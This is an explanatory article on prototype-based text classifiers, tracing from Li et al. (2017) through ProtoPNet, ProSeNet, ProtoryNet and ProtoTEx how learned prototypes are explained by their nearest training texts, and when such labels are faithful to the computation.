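# Explaining learned prototypes with their nearest training text, and when that text misrepresents them

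## What a prototype is, and what it means to explain it with a text

A prototype-based text classifier is a neural network that sorts texts into categories by comparing each new text with a fixed set of learned reference points, called prototypes. A common use is sentiment analysis. Given a restaurant review, the network computes how close the review is to each of perhaps a hundred prototypes, then outputs "positive" or "negative" depending on which prototypes are close and which label each one counts towards. This is a form of case-based reasoning, in which a new case gets its answer from similar known cases. The design is attractive because every prediction seems to come with an explanation, since a user can look up which prototypes were close to the review.

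A prototype is a list of several hundred numbers or more, which nobody can read, so developers show a stand-in, usually the training sentence closest to the prototype. Whether the network actually compared the review with that sentence depends on a detail of the calculation, but readers naturally assume that it did.

### One review, from words to verdict

Let $x$ be the review. An encoder $f$, typically a language model such as BERT, turns it into a vector $f(x)$ with $H$ coordinates, the encoding of $x$. For a large encoder $H$ may be 1,024. The next component, the prototype layer, holds $m$ vectors $p_1, \dots, p_m$, and each of them also has $H$ coordinates. Prototypes and encodings are therefore points in the same space, and the distance between any two of them is well defined. For each prototype $p_j$ the layer computes one number, the similarity $M_j$. A convenient choice is

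$$M_j = \exp\left(-\lVert f(x) - p_j \rVert^2\right),$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The similarity is 1 when the review's encoding coincides with the prototype and sinks towards 0 as the two move apart.

The final layer is a table of class weights $W$ with a row for each class and a column for each prototype. The entry $W_{c,j}$ is the number that fixes how much similarity to prototype $j$ counts for class $c$, or against it if the number is negative. The layer multiplies and adds:

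$$\text{logit of class } c = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{c,j}\, M_j .$$

A logit is a raw score for a class. The last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model predicts the class with the largest logit.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019) give an example with real numbers from a classifier they trained on Yelp restaurant reviews. The input praises excellent food, a clean room, friendly and efficient staff and a good atmosphere. The explanation lists three prototypes, each with its text, its similarity to the input and its weight for the class "positive". The last column below is similarity times weight.

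| Text shown for the prototype (shortened) | Similarity | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent food, nice decor, a little pricey | 0.86 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| Great food, service and views | 0.68 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| Great food, great service, unbelievable rolls | 0.50 | 2.82 | 1.41 |

The prototype with the lowest similarity of the three adds the most to the score because its class weight is much larger. An explanation that ranks prototypes by similarity alone can therefore put a less influential one first. The three contributions add up to about 3.6. The classifier gave "positive" a probability that rounds to 1.00, which requires the positive logit to exceed the negative one by at least 5.3, so prototypes outside the list supplied the rest.

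Some layers output the distance itself instead of a similarity, as in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017). A large number then means the input is *unlike* the prototype, so a weight in favour of a class has to be negative. In the simplest version, each class has one prototype, with a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for every other, and the model assigns the input to the class of the nearest prototype. A final layer may also add a constant to each logit. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) sets that constant to zero so that all information passes through the prototypes.

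These models are interesting to explain because the review affects the outcome only through $m$ numbers, each of which depends on the review and one prototype. Anyone who knew what the prototypes stood for could follow the final decision by hand, though the encoder would still be opaque.

### Why a prototype has no text of its own

The prototypes are parameters of the network, like the class weights, and typically start as random numbers. For each batch of labelled reviews, training computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and gradient descent shifts every coordinate of every prototype a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of these shifts, a prototype ends up at a point where the loss was low, but the procedure doesn't require any sentence to have its encoding at that point.

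Li and colleagues encourage each prototype to lie near a training example by adding a loss term that averages, over all prototypes, the squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training encoding. A second term averages, over all training examples, the squared distance from each encoding to its nearest prototype. Taken alone, this second term is smallest when a prototype lies at the mean of the encodings that cluster around it, and that mean is rarely one of the encodings. The classification error also moves prototypes in whatever direction separates the classes. Because training balances all of these terms, a prototype may end up very near an encoding but would match one exactly only by accident.

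Searching a larger pool of text would not remove the problem. A finite vocabulary yields only finitely many texts up to a given length, while the space of vectors is continuous, so almost every point in it is the encoding of no text at all. A recent mathematical result can look as though it contradicts this. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformer language models map different input texts to different internal representations, and they give an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from those representations. Their theorem runs from texts to vectors, however. Every text has a representation of its own, and it does not follow that every vector has a text. The algorithm recovers the input behind activations that some input produced, and no input produced the prototype. (The theorem also concerns the whole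 sequence of representations that a model computes for a text, whereas a prototype classifier compresses that sequence into a single vector.)

The word "prototype" has another meaning in few-shot classification. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) define the prototype of a class as the mean of the encodings of a few labelled examples. This mean usually matches no single example either, but one can always list the examples it was computed from, which is impossible for a prototype learned by gradient descent.

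### The nearest text, as a label and as a replacement

To put words to a prototype, developers search the training set. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training texts. The nearest text to prototype $p_j$ is the one whose index is

$$i^*(j) = \arg\min_{i} \lVert f(x_i) - p_j \rVert ,$$

that is, the value of $i$ for which the distance between the encoding and the prototype is smallest. Some models restrict the search to training texts of the prototype's own class. The search always succeeds. It returns a sentence whether the closest encoding is a hair's breadth away or far off in another part of the space, and the sentence looks the same on the page in both cases. The distance that remains is the faithfulness gap, which researchers first measured for text models in 2025.

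Two different things can happen once the search has found its text. In *labelling*, the developers print the text $x_{i^*(j)}$ beside the prototype and leave $p_j$ where it is. In *projection*, they overwrite the prototype with the encoding of that text:

$$p_j \leftarrow f(x_{i^*(j)}).$$

Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) present the two operations side by side in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*. Both use the same search and differ only in whether they assign the result to a caption or to the vector itself.

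In a toy example with two coordinates, training leaves a prototype at (2, 1), with a class weight of 2 for "positive". The nearest training review, "great food, slow service", has its encoding at (3, 1). A new review at (1, 1) has a squared distance of 1 to the prototype, so the similarity is exp(−1), about 0.37, and the prototype adds 0.74 to the positive logit. A reader who sees the prototype labelled "great food, slow service" concludes that the new review scored 0.74 for being like that sentence. But the squared distance from the new review to that sentence is 4. If the sentence's encoding had been in the prototype's place, the similarity would have been about 0.02 and the contribution 0.04. For a review at (4, 1), the prototype adds only 0.04, while the sentence's encoding would have added 0.74, so the label makes the prototype's contribution look too small.

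Projection moves the prototype to (3, 1) before anyone uses the model. The first review now adds 0.04, and the network does compare reviews with "great food, slow service". This changes the classifier, so some predictions may change, for better or worse. Labelling leaves the prototype at (2, 1), and the model's outputs would be the same if the caption were any other text. The captioned text may have helped to shape the prototype during training, along with thousands of others, but the model doesn't use it to classify a new review.

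Papers do not use these terms consistently. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) uses the heading "prototype projection" for a step that assigns a text to the prototype and leaves its vector unchanged, which is labelling. In work on image classifiers, "projection" normally means replacing the vector. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) describes that step as crucial to the claim of interpretability, because it equates each prototype with the encoding of a patch from a real training image. When a paper on text uses the word, readers have to check the formula to see whether the step replaces the vector or only assigns it a text.

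### Faithful and plausible

The toy label was a reasonable sentence to show because it was about restaurants and was the closest one available. A reader might well have found it convincing, but it was a poor guide to the computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplies the standard terms for these two qualities. An explanation is *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

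An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and the reverse. A full printout of $f(x)$, the prototypes and the class weights would be a faithful account of the final decision, but it would persuade nobody. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, generates a justification for the model's output. The justification reads well, but nothing ensures that it reflects the model's computation. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model arrived at it.

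Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's warnings about how to evaluate faithfulness apply to nearest texts. First, people's approval of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Second, better performance by users is not evidence either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Similarly, a study in which readers find the displayed reviews apt, or classify better with their help, does not show whether those reviews represent the prototype vectors.

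The other warning is about the phrase "inherently interpretable", which is often applied to models with built-in explanations, such as prototype classifiers. Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as a claim that needs checking like any other. They also argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than simply calling it faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. A graded judgment suits prototypes explained by their nearest training text, because the distance between the two can be anything from zero upwards.

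In a prototype classifier, the process that an explanation should reflect is explicit. Koulogeorge and colleagues take the model's reasoning to consist of the similarities and the class weights that multiply them. A faithful explanation then has to identify the prototypes that contributed most to the logit, which takes only arithmetic, and represent each of them correctly. The second task is harder because even a text whose encoding lies exactly on the prototype has many properties. "Great food, slow service" mentions food, contains a contrast, is short and has no verb, and the vector may reflect any of these.

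*Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for a vector to represent a property: the vector carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the vector could in principle misrepresent the property. The second condition is the hardest for a nearest text to meet, because the features a review shares with a prototype can be ones the classifier never uses, and the review can lack the one feature that changes the score. A reader therefore needs to know how a text must relate to a vector before the text can be taken as an account of what the vector encodes.

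## 2017 to 2021: from a trained decoder to prototypes moved onto real examples

In the earliest method for making prototypes readable, Li and colleagues trained a decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into inputs. They used it to draw the prototypes of an image classifier, without using nearest examples. Later classifiers, first for images and then for text, kept the encoder, the prototype layer and the final layer, but dropped the decoder and instead moved each prototype onto a real training example.

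### A decoder that draws the prototype

The 2017 model joins a prototype classifier to an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to reproduce their input. The encoder $f$ compresses an input into a short vector, and the decoder $g$ reconstructs the input from that vector. In the main experiment, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the encoder compressed each 784-pixel image into 40 numbers, and fifteen prototypes started as random points in that 40-dimensional space. Because a prototype has the same form as an encoding, the decoder can also turn prototype $p_j$ into a picture, $g(p_j)$.

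Training minimises a sum of four terms,

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2 ,$$

where $E$ is the classification error and

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g(f(x_i)) - x_i \rVert^2, \quad R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \min_i \lVert p_j - f(x_i) \rVert^2, \quad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j \lVert f(x_i) - p_j \rVert^2 .$$

The reconstruction loss $R$ compares each training image with the decoder's copy of it. $R_1$ draws prototypes towards encodings, and $R_2$ draws encodings towards prototypes. To save computing time, the search in $R_1$ covered only the current batch of 250 images rather than all 55,000.

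$R_1$ matters because the quality of a prototype's picture depends on how well the decoder works at the prototype's position. The reconstruction loss trains the decoder only on encodings of real images, not on the empty regions between them. Because the decoder is a continuous function, a prototype very close to a real encoding decodes to nearly the same picture as that encoding. Li and colleagues checked this on 1,859 rendered images of cars seen from eleven angles. When they removed $R_1$, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Removing only $R_2$ left some prototypes nearly alike, and the set failed to cover the data.

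On the digits, the model reached 99.22% test accuracy, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar size, and most decoded prototypes looked like handwriting. The decoder works on the same vector that the classifier uses, so this method has no faithfulness gap, and any error is in the decoded image.

A sharp decoded image can still mislead readers about a prototype's role. One of the fifteen prototypes decoded to a figure 2. The model classifies by distance, so a strongly negative weight ties a prototype to a class. This prototype's weights were −2.69 for "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8", so it was tied more strongly to 7 and 8 than to 2. Li and colleagues point out that the image turns into a 7 if one covers its tail, and into an 8 if one joins two of its ends.

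The method did not extend well beyond simple pictures. Narayanan and Bergen (2024) point out in their review, *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, that a decoded prototype need not correspond to any plausible instance. The group that replaced the decoder reported that it failed to produce realistic images of the prototypes when used on photographs. Text is harder still to decode, because a small error that would only blur an image changes a word in a sentence. Decoders for text embeddings appeared in this line of work only in 2025 and 2026.

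### ProtoPNet puts an example in the prototype's place

The replacement, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), came from the same group at Duke University. Chen, Li and colleagues presented it in *This Looks Like That*, a 2018 preprint that became a conference paper in 2019. Its main test was telling 200 bird species apart in photographs. A convolutional network turns each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image. A prototype is one vector of the same length, so it stands for a part, such as a head or a wing, whereas Li's prototypes stood for whole images. Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

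For every prototype the network computes the distance $d$ to each of the 49 patches and converts it to a similarity,

$$\log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the value finite at distance zero. Only the highest of the 49 values goes on to the final layer. In the paper's example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 on a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 on one of its wing.

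Training runs in three stages. First, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes while the class weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The loss includes a cluster cost, which pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the right species, and a separation cost, which pushes patches away from prototypes of the wrong species. The second stage, projection, searches only patches from training images of the prototype's own species. The last stage freezes the encoder and the prototypes and refits the class weights, with a penalty that pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero. Without this penalty, the finished network would classify an image as species A partly because it does not look like species B.

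The order of the stages is essential because a prototype equals the encoding of its patch only while the encoder stays as it was at projection. Another step of gradient descent would change $f(x)$ and $p_j$ separately, and they would no longer be equal. After projection, ProtoPNet adjusts only the class weights, so the equality still holds in the finished model.

Chen and colleagues also described the problem with skipping this step. In other image networks, they wrote, one can find "prototypes" only after training, by looking for whatever activates a filter most strongly and treating that as the filter's meaning. Because such prototypes take no part in the computation, explanations built on them are not always faithful to the network's decisions. The same objection applies to labelling, which text models adopted a few years later.

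Even in ProtoPNet, someone has to choose which pixels to show the user, because each prototype is the encoding of one cell in a coarse grid. Chen and colleagues enlarge the map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and crop the photograph to the smallest rectangle containing the top 5% of values. The crop is therefore an estimate of what the vector covers, even though the vector comes from a known image.

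With six encoders, ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds ranged from 2.9 percentage points above the corresponding plain network to 3.5 below it. These differences reflect the whole design, so they do not show how much projection alone reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues addressed that question with a theorem.

### When projection leaves a prediction unchanged

Let $x$ be an image that the network correctly assigns to class $c$ before projection. For each prototype, let $b$ and $a$ be its positions before and after projection, and let $z$ be the patch encoding of $x$ nearest to $b$. The theorem has four conditions.

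- **A1.** For every prototype, $z$ is also the patch encoding of $x$ nearest to $a$.
- **A2.** There is a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for which two things hold. Every prototype of a wrong class satisfies $\lVert a-b \rVert \le \theta \lVert z-b \rVert - \sqrt{\epsilon}$, with $\theta = \min\left(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1,\; 1-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2-\delta}}\right)$. Every prototype of class $c$ satisfies $\lVert a-b \rVert \le (\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\lVert z-b \rVert$ and $\lVert z-b \rVert \le \sqrt{1-\delta}$.
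- **A3.** Every class has the same number $m'$ of prototypes.
- **A4.** The class weight is 1 between a prototype and its own class and 0 between a prototype and any other class.

Under these conditions, projection lowers the logit of the correct class by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and raises the logit of any other class by at most the same amount. If the two highest logits lie at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ apart before projection, the prediction for $x$ stays the same.

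A2 limits how far each prototype may move relative to its distance from the nearest patch of the input image. A prototype far from every patch may move a long way, because its similarity is low before and after, while one that nearly coincides with a patch is allowed to move very little. For the wrong classes, $\theta$ reaches its maximum of 0.2 when $\delta$ is about 0.44, so their prototypes may move at most a fifth of their distance to the nearest patch, whatever the value of $\delta$. A2 also requires every prototype of the correct class to have a patch of the image within a distance of 1, so a photograph that hides the bird's head could fail for that reason alone.

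In Chen and colleagues' summary, small moves do not change predictions made "with some confidence". The confidence required is high. The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ always lies between 2 and 2.25, so with ten prototypes per class, $\Delta_{\max}$ is at least 6.9 and the top two logits must differ by at least 13.9, which means odds of about a million to one between the two classes. The same minimum applies even when $\delta$ is close to zero, although A2 then permits almost no movement and the logits would barely change. The bound is therefore loose, and an image that fails the test may well keep its prediction.

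ProtoPNet itself does not satisfy A4 when it first projects its prototypes, because the weights to other classes are still −0.5 and a later stage shrinks them. The theorem also does not cover text classifiers with freely learned class weights or a different similarity function, so whether projection changes their predictions has to be tested experimentally.

### ProSeNet brings projection to text

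ProSeNet, the prototype sequence network of Ming and colleagues, applied the idea to sequences: restaurant reviews, protein chains, heartbeats and fault logs from cars. Its encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates an internal state with each word of a text. The state after the last word encodes the whole text.

Ming and colleagues considered Li's decoder but rejected it because a decoder may fail to turn a prototype into a meaningful sequence, and training one alongside the classifier takes a lot of computation. Projection avoids both problems because its result is a sequence that somebody wrote. ProtoPNet restricts the search to one class, but ProSeNet searches the whole training set because it does not assign prototypes to classes in advance. Instead, the class weights learned in training determine how each prototype relates to the classes.

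Projection takes place every four epochs, or passes through the training data. In between, gradient descent keeps moving the prototypes and the encoder, so each prototype drifts away from its text until the next projection puts it back. The text users see therefore matches the prototype exactly only if training ends with a projection. Ming and colleagues don't say that it does. The three training runs whose lengths they report lasted 24 epochs on the fault logs, 36 on the heartbeats and 40 on the proteins. These are all multiples of four, which is consistent with a final projection but doesn't establish one.

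Two further choices make the explanations easier to follow. ProSeNet uses the similarity $\exp(-d^2)$ in place of Li's raw distances, and it forbids negative class weights. A prototype can then only speak for a class, and a reader can add up contributions without having to subtract evidence against. The paper's illustration is the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", which the model classifies as negative because of two prototypes:

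| Text of the prototype | Similarity | Weight for "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| good food but worst service | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

The two contributions raise the negative logit by 1.78. If nothing else contributed to either class, the softmax would give "negative" a probability of about 86%. The review complains about slow service. One prototype contains almost the same complaint, but it has the lower similarity because the encoder places the review closer to a text with the same turn from praise to blame. Ming and colleagues observed that some prototypes in their Yelp model capture such turns, marked by words like "but".

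Projection lets anyone check these numbers. A similarity of 0.69 corresponds to a distance of 0.61, so if the prototype is the encoding of "good food but worst service", encoding that sentence and the review must give vectors 0.61 apart. If the sentence were only a label, with a faithfulness gap of 0.5, its distance from the review could be anything from 0.11 to 1.11, and its similarity anything from 0.99 down to 0.29.

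Real reviews contain words that have no bearing on the verdict, and for these ProSeNet has a simplification step. Instead of projecting onto a complete training text, it looks for a subsequence, a text with some words left out, whose encoding lies near the prototype:

$$p_i \leftarrow f(s_i), \qquad s_i = \arg\min_{s \in \mathrm{sub}(X)} \lVert f(s) - p_i \rVert .$$

Here $\mathrm{sub}(X)$ is the set of all subsequences of the training texts. A 25-word review alone has more than 33 million, so the program uses a beam search. It starts from the three training texts closest to the prototype, tries deleting each word in turn, keeps the three best results and repeats. On the Yelp reviews, simplification cut the average prototype length from 20.1 words to 15.1 without a significant change in accuracy.

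The shortened text goes through the encoder again and the prototype takes that new encoding, so the caption still matches the vector. It would not match if the developers had deleted words from the caption alone. One small drawback is that prototypes are no longer, strictly speaking, all observed sequences. The retained words of one Yelp prototype, joined together, read "pizza is good but wo n't slow not", a sentence nobody wrote. The paper prints the full review with the retained words in capitals, and only the capitalized words belong to the prototype.

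In classifying reviews shorter than 25 words as positive or negative, ProSeNet scored 95.5%, against 95.6% for the same kind of LSTM without prototypes. The prototypes made the model more readable with almost no loss in performance, though this result is for very short texts.

### ProtoryNet ties prototypes to sentences

*Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) compares prototypes with individual sentences rather than whole texts. A long review may praise the food, complain about the wait and end in disappointment, so no single prototype resembles all of it. The paper's model, ProtoryNet, encodes each sentence separately with a pretrained transformer, finds the most similar prototype and sets the similarities to all others to nearly zero. A five-sentence review becomes a sequence of five prototypes, which an LSTM uses to classify the review.

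After training, Hong and colleagues discard prototypes that few sentences match. On six datasets, keeping between 7 and 23 of the 200 prototypes was enough to preserve accuracy. The Yelp model kept 15, which fit on half a page and ranged from "I love this place" to "Food was terrible". It reached 96.2% accuracy, against 96.7% for the transformer classifier DistilBERT. With so few prototypes, some matches are rough. The model matches "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" to a prototype in which a customer would rather spend that kind of money somewhere with good service. On its own, that prototype scores 0.028 on a scale where 1 is positive. The explanation is also less complete than ProSeNet's. The model classifies with an LSTM, which has no table of class weights, so a reader can see which prototypes occurred and in what order but cannot calculate how much each one contributed to the prediction.

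It is hard to establish whether ProtoryNet's prototypes coincide with their sentences. They do at first, because training starts from the encodings of actual sentences chosen by clustering, but gradient descent then moves them. The paper's 2023 version describes a projection every ten epochs, like the one in ProSeNet and ProtoPNet, but the formula beside that description returns a sentence and assigns no new value to the vector. In the step-by-step algorithm, projection occurs only once, at the end, after the final layers have finished training. Taken literally, this procedure labels each prototype with a sentence without moving the prototype onto it.

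### Close in latent space, unlike to the eye

By 2021, the established purpose of projection was to make the displayed example and the vector the same thing. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Adrian Hoffmann and three co-authors at ETH Zurich asked whether that is enough. They argued that "this looks like that" explains something only if the network scores two image patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this equivalence on ProtoPNets trained with projection on the bird photographs.

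In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used crafted noise to move a prototype's match to a different part of the image. They took a correctly classified photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a head prototype that the network had matched to the bird's head. They then searched for a tiny change to the image that would lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. They tried to relocate each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 correctly classified test images, and counted an image as a success if at least one moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of the images with one encoder (ResNet-18) and 93.0% with another (ResNet-34). In the examples they display, the network still classifies the species correctly, but its explanation matches the bird's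 stomach to a head prototype.

Such noise doesn't arise by chance, and Hoffmann and colleagues say the result is not overly surprising. Their other experiment needs no attacker. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all images of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality, a change people barely notice. This could happen when training data come from different sources. The trained networks did well on test images with the same compression, but accuracy collapsed when the test images were uncompressed.

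| Encoder | Half of species compressed: tested with the same compression | Half of species compressed: tested without | Remedy: tested with the same compression | Remedy: tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Networks trained on ordinary images score between 75.8% and 79.6%, so compression made the task easier, presumably because the networks could tell from its traces which half of the species a bird belonged to. Without the traces, accuracy fell to just under half, about as expected if the networks now assigned most clean images to the species that had been clean in training. The prototype that best matched a compressed image often scored far lower on the clean version, where other prototypes ranked highest.

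Projection had worked correctly here. Each prototype was exactly the encoding of a real patch, and the picture showed that patch, including its compression traces. But the similarity depended partly on those traces, which a person cannot see. A reader who saw a wing could not tell from the picture which of the patch's properties affected the similarity.

Both remedies in the paper partly work. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case noise to the training images, cut the success rate of the relocation attack from 99.5% to 34.0% and from 93.0% to 27.0%. But it also reduced accuracy on clean images from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, which few users would accept. To address the compression problem, the researchers compressed each training image with a probability of one half, whatever its species. As the right-hand columns of the table show, accuracy no longer depends on compression,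 and similarity scores became steadier, though not entirely stable.

Later image studies have mostly added to the doubt. The review *This looks like what?* (2025) lists three reasons researchers give for considering ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is simple, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Projection guarantees that a prototype is part of the data, but not that the part is meaningful. Chen and colleagues had reported that the patches nearest to a prototype generally share one concept. They found that the exceptions were mostly background prototypes, which pruning could remove. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found instead that ProtoPNet's prototypes mainly captured low-level image characteristics, and that pruning did not consistently remove background prototypes.

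Some newer work tries to say more about what a prototype responds to. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) noted that people and networks may judge similarity differently, and proposed explaining the prototypes themselves after training. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits prototypes that mix concepts. On synthetic birds, its method split a prototype that had represented both a red wing with a leg and a leg alone. According to *OPAL* (2026), recent image models emphasise matching prototypes to features that people recognise.

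Other studies question how prototypes are projected and used to explain predictions. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes how an attacker could use the projection step to swap in uninformative examples. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives a counterexample to the practice of explaining a prediction by its few most strongly activated prototypes, and calls for formal guarantees. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the formal approach to more architectures.

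### What applies to text

All of these experiments used images, and some of their findings depend on that. Pixels can change by amounts too small to see, whereas the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a character. Readers may overlook altered spellings and near-synonyms, but they can find them by comparing the two versions. The success rates above don't measure how often such edits would mislead a text classifier. Moving a match from head to stomach also requires a grid of patches. ProSeNet has one encoding for the whole review, so a match can't move from one part of the review to another. It also doesn't need ProtoPNet's uncertain crop, because the text to print is exactly the text that was encoded.

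The compression experiment applies to text more directly. Reviews from one website may be longer than those from another, or have a standard closing line or unusual punctuation. If one class comes mostly from that site, a text encoder can pick up these cues just as the image encoders picked up JPEG traces. The prototype would then be a real review, correctly displayed. Readers could see the cues, unlike compression traces, but they would have no reason to single them out and would focus on what the review says about the food.

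Ming and colleagues' user study gives some direct evidence on text. Participants saw a review and three prototypes, the model's best match and two random ones, and were asked which expressed the most similar sentiment. Excluding questions where most chose "none of the above", the majority agreed with the model 61.8% of the time. Individual participants agreed with the majority only 66.7% of the time, so much of the disagreement is among the readers themselves. In the sample question, all three prototypes are glowing reviews, so their sentiments are hard to tell apart. The researchers then revised 13 of the 80 prototypes and deleted 5, which raised agreement with the model to 68.2% and barely changed its accuracy. Hong and colleagues put similar questions to 111 people and found closer agreement for ProtoryNet's single sentences than for ProSeNet's whole reviews.

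Such studies measure only plausibility, and neither they nor projection can show which property of a review produced the match. Faithful Projection, the 2025 fix that again replaces the prototype with the encoding of a real text, has the same limit.

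## 2022 and 2023: transformer text models show the nearest text but leave the vector in place

Projection is still possible with transformers. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (2021) presents Proto-Trex, a transformer-based classifier whose developers could project each prototype onto its nearest neighbour, and reports that doing so traded some accuracy for interpretability. Three models from the next two years explain each prototype with the nearest training text but skip projection, so the learned vector stays unchanged. ProtoTEx detects propaganda in news sentences, ProtoPatient predicts diagnoses from hospital notes, and proto-lm handles sentiment and inference tasks.

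### ProtoTEx keeps two losses and drops the decoder

Das and colleagues built ProtoTEx on Li's 2017 classifier, with the transformer BART-large as encoder. Their data were 21,230 sentences from news articles, of which 35.2% contain propaganda, and they settled on 20 prototypes. The loss is

$$L = L_{ce} + \lambda_1 L_{p1} + \lambda_2 L_{p2} .$$

Here $L_{ce}$ is the classification error, $L_{p1}$ is Li's $R_1$, which draws each prototype towards a training text, and $L_{p2}$ is Li's $R_2$, which draws each training text towards a prototype. Das and colleagues explain in a footnote that they omitted Li's reconstruction loss because it made training unstable. Without it there is no decoder to make the prototypes readable. They cite ProtoPNet for learning prototypes of parts of images, but their own training procedure has no projection step.

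That left $L_{p1}$ as the only link between a prototype and a text, and the published algorithm keeps that link loose. It alternates between two loops. The first moves only the prototypes, to lower $L_{p1}$. The second changes only the encoder and the class weights, to lower $L_{ce}$ and $L_{p2}$. The classification error therefore never moves a prototype directly, which should help keep prototypes near texts. But the algorithm computes $L_{p1}$ one batch at a time. With 20 sentences in a batch, balanced between the classes, a propaganda prototype has about ten candidates and moves towards the closest. The next batch has different candidates, so the prototype is likely to settle among several sentences instead of on one. Each round ends with the encoder loop, which shifts the encodings of all the sentences but not the prototypes, so even a prototype that had landed exactly on a sentence would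 probably no longer match it.

One of the 20 prototypes stands for all sentences without propaganda. Das and colleagues gave this class its own prototype because its sentences may have little in common except the absence of propaganda. They observe that a summary of such a sentence gives only weak, noisy evidence for the class. The nearest text has the same problem, because any sentence shown for this prototype has a topic that readers will notice, even though it may have nothing to do with why the model found no propaganda.

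After training, Das and colleagues rank the training sentences by their distance to each prototype. To explain a prediction, they rank the prototypes by their distance to the new sentence and show the training sentences nearest to the closest prototypes. In their example, the input describes a scandal that has set off a "feeding frenzy". The explanation includes a sentence about Americans who see an investigation as a "witch hunt" and a question about whether the FBI thinks people won't speculate. In the dataset, the first is labelled as name-calling and the second as doubt. The loaded phrases are highlighted in the published table, but Das and colleagues note that the model did not produce the highlights. A reader who sees "witch hunt" next to "feeding frenzy" will readily notice what the phrases have in common, whether or not the prototype encodes it.

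### What "faithful by design" covers

Das and colleagues argue for faithfulness in one sentence: because a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the predictions, "explanations derived by the prototypes are faithful by design".

The argument is right about how prototypes lead to a prediction, since an explanation that gives the distances to the prototypes and the class weights gives the calculation itself. But the argument leaves out how each prototype is matched to text. The words the reader sees come from a search that runs after training, and no prediction depends on its result.

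If someone deletes the displayed sentence from the archive after training, every prediction stays the same, but the search now returns the second-nearest sentence as the explanation. The linear layer is as direct as before, so by the same argument the new explanation would also count as faithful by design, and so would the hundredth-nearest sentence. Because this argument applies equally to every possible caption, it can't be used to distinguish good captions from bad ones.

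Das and colleagues object that SelfExplain, another text classifier that shows similar training examples, does not directly integrate those examples into its decision. They say ProtoTEx does so through its learned prototypes. But ProtoTEx uses the prototypes to decide, not the displayed examples, so the objection applies to it as well. In their experiments, a nearest-neighbour baseline, which does decide by comparing real sentences, reached a macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight) of 0.67, against 0.75 for ProtoTEx. This gave developers some reason to prefer learned vectors, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prototypes.

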